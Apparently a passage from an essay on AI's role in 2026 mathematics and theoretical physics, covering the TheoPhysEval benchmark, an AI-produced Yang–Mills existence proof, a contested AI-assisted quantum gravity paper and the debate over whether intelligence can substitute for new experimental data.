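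Within about eight hours, several people had told Vakil about problems they had found in the manuscript with the help of AI models. Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Conrad as saying the manuscript is "undergoing major revision", and Mowshowitz writes that even Masullo considers it far from ready. Persiflage doubts that it will succeed, partly because of second-hand reports of earlier ambitious claims. He gives little weight to the AI objections, however, because ChatGPT often treats easily fixable errors as serious.

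If the proof can be repaired, it would nearly rule out a discovery ceiling for the Riemann hypothesis, because one person would have found most of the argument without AI. We would learn much less from its failure. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that an unaided person could prove the hypothesis with a feasible amount of effort and, if so, a 5% chance that this manuscript is right. Its failure should then lower your estimate from 50% to just under 49%, while its success would raise it to 100%.

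A late success would be harder to interpret, because anyone repairing the manuscript now can read Alpöge's proof and use AI models to look for gaps. The draft that Vakil posted on 20 November is therefore the best record of how far Masullo got without that help, and the evidence for human ability will depend on how much of the draft survives.

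## AI in theoretical physics

Theoretical physicists had access to much the same AI models as mathematicians in 2026, but fundamental physics is short of new measurements. If ability alone had been holding both fields back, physics should have made progress similar to that of mathematics that year. AI should instead have sped up calculations without settling any large question about nature if the constraint was a lack of experiments.

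So far the second description fits better. But this is only a partial test, because problems in physics are also vaguer than those in mathematics, and most of the answers can't be checked automatically.

### Fifty unpublished calculations

In the spring of 2026 Suvrat Raju, a theorist in Bengaluru, gave an AI model a problem he had solved but never published. The model got it wrong but did better than he expected (Kagan-Kans, 2026, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*). Raju and a colleague then asked specialists around the world for more problems of this kind.

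Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 problems for *TheoPhysEval*. Each had to come from current research and have an answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and not available anywhere. Some contributors used results from their own notes, but more often they changed the conditions of a calculation they had recently published. Raju, for example, had co-written a paper on a black hole in five dimensions. His problem was to find the four-dimensional version's Page time, when the entropy of its radiation stops growing. The new equations have no exact solution, so a solver has to write a program that handles the points where they break down. This took Raju about a day, and he estimates that other experts would have needed several.

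The organizers graded only numbers, because the same formula can be written in many forms and a language model might misjudge whether two forms are equivalent. If an answer was a formula, the question gave a value for each quantity in it. Each AI agent tried each problem once, without hints, and had eight hours for most problems.

| Agent | Correct with web search (of 50) | Correct without web search | Cost with web search, at list prices |
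|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $95 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $37 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $312 |

Astra's answers cost about $2.30 each. It scored nearly 90% at first, so the organizers gave it the human solutions and prompted it to find where it had gone wrong. Its output attributed the mistakes to the human solutions, and the contributors agreed after checking. The corrections raised its score to 98%, which implies that four or five of the 50 expert solutions contained an error.

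Only 20 months earlier, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) had found that models could solve few research-level problems and were of limited use to researchers. Raju told Kagan-Kans that he would not make a second version of his test, because people had already contributed the hardest problems they could.

The test measures skill and breadth more than originality. Chandra and colleagues call its problems "turn-the-crank" because they extend known results with known techniques, and they advised contributors to publish anything important rather than submit it. They doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems. The agents did almost as well without web search, so they had apparently memorized much of the literature. For calculations like these, AI has largely removed the burden of knowledge.

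The one problem that no agent solved was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, which is closer than the other problems to what a theorist does with unexplained data. But the intended solution also involved a play on the wording of the question, so the failure may have little to do with physics.

### What physicists use AI for

Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that Andrew Strominger, who helped to count the possible internal states of a black hole in 1996, was unimpressed by his first attempts to use ChatGPT. Early in 2026 he and his colleagues used it to study how gluons scatter. They had worked out the formulas by hand for up to six gluons, but the number of terms grows faster than exponentially with the number of gluons. OpenAI says that GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these formulas, found a pattern and proposed one formula for any number of gluons.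 Another version of the model then reached the same formula and proved it in about 12 hours.

Most uses are more routine. Juan Maldacena told Kagan-Kans that he uses AI to search the literature and do some calculations, and that it helps physicists with calculations that used to be too long. Edward Witten, the most-cited living theorist, credits Claude in recent papers. Andreas Karch, who wrote one of the faulty solutions in Raju's test, keeps agents running around the clock and has Astra look for mistakes in one of his old papers each day. Astra nearly always finds something, but this may exaggerate how many papers are wrong, because a model asked to find faults tends to produce some.

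In these examples, AI mostly supplied labour. A Turkish physicist reported that Claude took 10 hours to redo the core of his doctoral thesis, on which he had spent a year and 500 pages of calculations. *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (任平生, 2026), a Chinese overview of AI in physics, describes another case. In 1983 Stephen Hawking and Don Page found that, at a critical temperature, a model universe full of hot gas abruptly turns into one containing a black hole. Physicists wanted to know whether the change is also abrupt in a related theory without gravity. By 2003 they knew which calculation would answer this, but it was so laborious that nobody finished it. In November 2026 several copies of Claude did each step independently, compared results and found that the change is abrupt.

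More calculation has led to more papers. 任平生 reports that submissions in high-energy theory rose by about 30% in the first ten months of 2026, compared with the same months of 2025. Annual growth had not exceeded 8% in the previous 20 years. Many of the new papers are rough, and physicists can't read them all. If Chu and Evans are right that researchers in crowded fields overlook new ideas, AI could help physicists write a good theory and still make it harder for that theory to get attention.

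### The existence of Yang–Mills theory

The largest AI result in theoretical physics so far is on the border with mathematics. In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills proposed the type of theory that now describes every force in the Standard Model. To make a prediction, physicists take an average over all the possible configurations of a field A, and give each configuration the weight

e^(−S), where S = (1/4g²) ∫ F²

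F is the strength of the field and g determines how strongly the field interacts with itself. A field has a value at every point in space and time, so the average covers infinitely many variables, and nobody had proved that the average is well defined.

In practice, physicists replace space-time with a grid of evenly spaced points. The average then covers a finite number of variables, so a computer can estimate it. Roughly, the theory "exists" if the results converge as the spacing shrinks to zero and the limit obeys the basic rules of quantum theory and relativity.

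Physicists had good reason to expect that it would. In 1973 David Gross and others found that the force gets weaker at short distances, approximately as

g² ≈ constant / ln(1/(aΛ))

where Λ is a fixed energy scale. As a shrinks, g slowly falls to zero and the theory becomes easier to control. Grid calculations that include quarks also give the proton's mass correctly to within a few per cent.

In late October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, the version without quarks. The company also claimed existence proofs for the full theory of the strong force and for a unified theory that includes the Standard Model, according to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026). OpenAI gave the proofs to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by Gross.

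*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) describes the committee's experience. Lean could confirm that the proof was valid, so the committee's main task was to determine whether it proved what OpenAI had announced. The first theorem was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee devised stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier work. On 25 November they released the remaining material without assessing it, so the larger claims are still unchecked.

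The prize problem also requires a mass gap, meaning that every particle in the theory has at least some fixed positive mass. Gluons are massless, but simulations suggest that the lightest particle made only of gluons has somewhat less than twice the mass of a proton. Nobody has proved that the mass gap exists. 任平生 adds that some critics object to calling the existence proof half of the solution, because the official problem asks for a stronger kind of existence.

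Many physicists reacted calmly. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a blog post by a physicist, explains that they already had reliable approximations and simulations and rarely needed a rigorous definition. Decades of collider experiments had confirmed the theory's predictions. The proof gives mathematicians something they lacked, but it doesn't predict a new particle or measurement. A proof that the theory could not exist would have surprised physicists more, because they would then have needed to find out what the theory was approximating.

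The problem's age is also weak evidence of a ceiling. According to 4 gravitons, few people had worked on it because most physicists didn't know enough mathematics, most mathematicians didn't know enough physics, and it seemed too hard and not urgent enough to build a career on. Mathematicians had sketched a route in the 1980s, but the remaining calculations were extremely painful. Specialization, incentives and a shortage of labour could all account for the delay. The proof might still be a test of human comprehension. It runs to 1,147 pages, and when the committee released the code on 10 November, its members said that they had needed AI to digest it and did not fully understand it.

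### A proposed quantum theory of gravity

*An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026), a much more ambitious paper published on 25 November, proposes a quantum theory of gravity for four-dimensional space-time. Chandrasekaran, a Stanford physicist who also works at OpenAI, developed several of the calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra over many months. He used about 400 million tokens, at least 20 times as many as the average result in OpenAI's October release probably took.

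The theory deals with a region called a causal diamond, which is defined by two events, one later than the other. The diamond contains everything that a light signal from the first event can reach in time to send a signal to the second. Its boundary consists of two cones of light rays, which meet at a surface called the corner. Einstein's equations constrain the data on the boundary, and on a light cone these constraints are simple enough to solve exactly. Chandrasekaran solves them first and then applies quantum rules to the remaining data.

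He also argues that gravity removes its own infinities. The infinities appear in the separate terms of a series in powers of Newton's constant G, but a sum can be finite even if its terms are not. For a simple example, take

1/(1 + GN) = 1 − GN + G²N² − …

As N grows, each term after the first grows without limit, but the fraction on the left stays between 0 and 1. Chandrasekaran claims that something similar happens in his theory because gravitational waves focus the light rays that pass through them.

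This focusing also gives him a kind of clock. A cone of rays takes longer to grow to a given size if gravitational waves are squeezing it. For a round corner of radius r, and leaving out a small region near the tip, the clock reading is

r × ∫ e^(Ξ(v)) dv, for v from 0 to 1

where v is the fraction of the final radius that the cone has reached and Ξ(v) is the focusing so far. In the classical theory Ξ is never negative, so the reading is at least r. A limit of ℓ on the clock therefore limits the corner's area to 4πℓ². Chandrasekaran argues that a diamond with such a limit has only finitely many independent quantum states. He goes on to derive the Bekenstein–Hawking entropy, a known correction to it for large black holes, and Einstein's equations with their first quantum corrections.

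### Oppenheim's and Mogni's objections

Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, replied the next day that the paper "doesn't even come close" to establishing such a theory. He is a physicist at University College London who works on a rival approach in which gravity isn't quantum. He objects to the general strategy of starting with a classical theory and turning its quantities into quantum ones. The order in which position and momentum are multiplied matters in quantum physics but not in classical physics, so one classical formula can lead to several quantum theories. Solving the constraints before applying the quantum rules adds another choice, and the result may differ from that of imposing them afterward.

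He has three more specific complaints. Chandrasekaran calculates the black hole entropy without counting the arrangements behind it, and the proof that their number is finite assumes its conclusion. Chandrasekaran also assumes as an axiom that the theory has the symmetry of general relativity, under which the choice of coordinates makes no difference. His argument that the theory reduces to Einstein's relies on an energy operator that he never constructs.

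Oppenheim also asked a group of Claude agents to list the known obstacles to this kind of theory and check what the paper does about each one.

| Treatment in the paper | Obstacles (of 21) |
|---|---|
| Solved | 1, a minor one |
| Sidestepped | 7 |
| Assumed away | 6 |
| Not mentioned | 7 |

This count is less useful than the three complaints because the obstacles differ greatly in importance, sidestepping one can be legitimate, and Oppenheim had not checked every detail of the agents' work.

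Three days later, Mogni (2026) made a more technical criticism in *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"*, which addressed the claim that a limit on the clock leaves a finite number of states. Quantum uncertainty means that gravitational waves can't be completely absent, so there is always some focusing. In a simplified version of the theory, Mogni divides each light ray into shorter and shorter intervals and adds up the least possible focusing. The total grows at least as fast as the square of the number of intervals, so using ten times as many intervals makes it at least about 100 times as large. Eventually every state exceeds any limit on the clock, so the finite number of allowed states would be zero.

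Subtracting this unavoidable focusing removes the problem, but Ξ could then be negative, and the limit on the corner's area would no longer follow. Mogni agrees with Oppenheim that the proof of finiteness needs a separate argument. It is not yet known whether the full theory has the same defect as the simplified one. Mogni suspects it does, but a single allowed state with finite focusing would prove him wrong.

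Chandrasekaran concedes some of this in his closing section. He writes that a fully rigorous proof that the clock is well defined "remains to be done". He doesn't know whether his rules determine a unique quantum theory, or whether imposing the constraints later would give the same theory, though he shows that it does in one simple case. He considers calculating how two gravitons scatter an important test, but leaves it for future work.

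The paper is still a research proposal with an unproved central step, so it is weak evidence that AI can supply the ability quantum gravity research has lacked. It is also a poor example of a comprehension ceiling, since one specialist found a precise gap in it in four days.

### Checking consistency and checking truth

Mogni's question is mathematical, and Lean could check a proof of the answer. But even a complete proof that Chandrasekaran's theory is consistent would not establish that it describes our universe. Lean checks what follows from the axioms people choose, and physicists are still trying to discover the axioms of fundamental physics.

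If the proof checker Lean had existed in 1915, it could have verified the mathematics of both Einstein's and Nordström's theories of gravity, but physicists would still have needed Mercury's orbit to choose between them. The physicist Daniel Harlow, quoted by 任平生, says that nobody can give him a Lean certificate for the correct theory of quantum gravity, and that by the time he has a calculation to do, he may already have finished 95% of the work.

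Consistency is still a demanding requirement, because a candidate for quantum gravity has to reproduce general relativity where experiments have confirmed it. An AI system could rule out many candidates by finding contradictions. But the lack of experimental tests also lets bad theories accumulate. 任平生 cites one physicist's count, in which the number of papers about unified field theories on Zenodo, an open archive, increased more than 300-fold in two years.

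### How far intelligence can go without new data

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks in the 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" how much each further increase in intelligence would add to progress, as economists ask about extra labour or capital. He uses particle physics as an example, arguing that its researchers are already very ingenious but have too little accelerator data to choose between their theories. He doubts that superintelligence would help them drastically, except perhaps by getting a larger accelerator built sooner.

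Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had argued nearly the opposite in his story "That Alien Message" (2008). In it, a much more intelligent humanity receives a message coded in changes in the stars, one picture per decade, and works out a great deal about the senders' universe from the first few pictures. Yudkowsky concludes that scientists use their data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

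The webcam example can be checked with some arithmetic. Three frames are enough to estimate acceleration:

acceleration = (x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) / t²

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the apple's positions and t is the time between frames. At 30 frames per second, the quantity in brackets is about 1.1 centimetres. Near the Earth's surface, Einstein's corrections to Newton's theory are typically less than one part in a billion. The two theories would therefore place the apple in positions that differ by less than a tenth of the width of an atom, which no webcam could detect.

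Yudkowsky's claim survives this, because he says only that the superintelligence would be considering general relativity, not that it would know the theory was true. Amodei's claim is about choosing between theories. The rule for updating beliefs makes the difference clear:

new odds of A over B = old odds × P(data | A) / P(data | B)

If theories A and B give the data the same probability, the data don't change the odds between them, however intelligent the person or machine doing the calculation. But a more intelligent person or machine can think of a new theory C, show that A is inconsistent, or work out a missed prediction that makes existing data support one theory more than the other.

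The two arguments therefore disagree mainly about whether existing data are enough to find a better theory. The strongest evidence for Yudkowsky would be a theory that explained numbers physicists have already measured, such as the ratio of the muon's mass to the electron's. No AI system has produced one. AI systems became far better at calculation between early 2025 and late 2026, but Chandra and colleagues still knew of no notable breakthrough that agents had made on their own.

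That record fits Amodei's view, but it has at least three other explanations. First, GPT-6 Astra appeared only in September 2026, and one physicist estimates that AI in physics is 6 to 12 months behind AI in mathematics. Second, agents may lack abilities that the test didn't measure. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, agents are poor at replacing a problem that is too hard with an easier but equally interesting one, and the new problems they propose focus on uninteresting details. Third, developers can reward a model for a correct proof or number, but they have no such signal for a good theory of nature. A lack of experiments would then hold back the training of AI systems as well as physicists' ability to choose between theories.

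These systems are also far less able than the minds in Yudkowsky's story. They match or exceed experts at calculation, but we can't infer from that what a mind with much better physical judgement would notice. A more direct test would be to train a capable model only on material from before 1915 and see whether it proposed general relativity. Success would show that existing data can support a major new theory, though failure might only mean that too little had been written by then to train the model well.

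### Old data and new instruments

Machine learning has found evidence in old collision data for an effect that physicists had looked for without a clear result. In 1980 theorists suggested that protons might always contain a small contribution from charm quarks, even though a charm quark is heavier than a proton. In 2022 the NNPDF collaboration tested this by fitting neural networks to results from decades of experiments, without assuming how momentum is shared among the particles inside a proton. The fit gave evidence for the charm quarks at about three standard deviations.

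This supports a modest version of Yudkowsky's argument, since a better analysis extracted more information from the same measurements. But people had posed the question 42 years earlier, and either answer would have fitted the Standard Model. The evidence is also below the usual standard for a discovery, and another group that analysed similar data found it less convincing. More collisions would help settle the matter.

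AI can also help with the shortage of data by designing better instruments. In 2025, Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari described a program that started with a large, flexible arrangement of lasers and mirrors and repeatedly adjusted it to make it more sensitive to gravitational waves. It found dozens of designs that, in simulations, outperformed a leading human plan for a future detector. For some kinds of event, the best could survey up to 50 times the volume of space, which means seeing about 3.7 times as far. One early design reduced quantum noise with a method that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had put into practice.

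The amount of data physicists can collect therefore partly depends on ability, because a better designer can get more data from the same budget. Amodei allows for this when he mentions building an accelerator sooner. But someone still has to build the instrument and wait for results. LIGO, the American observatory that first detected gravitational waves, took about two decades from the start of construction to its first detection. A new collider would probably take at least as long, and an AI system that designed stronger magnets or cheaper tunnels would shorten only part of the wait.
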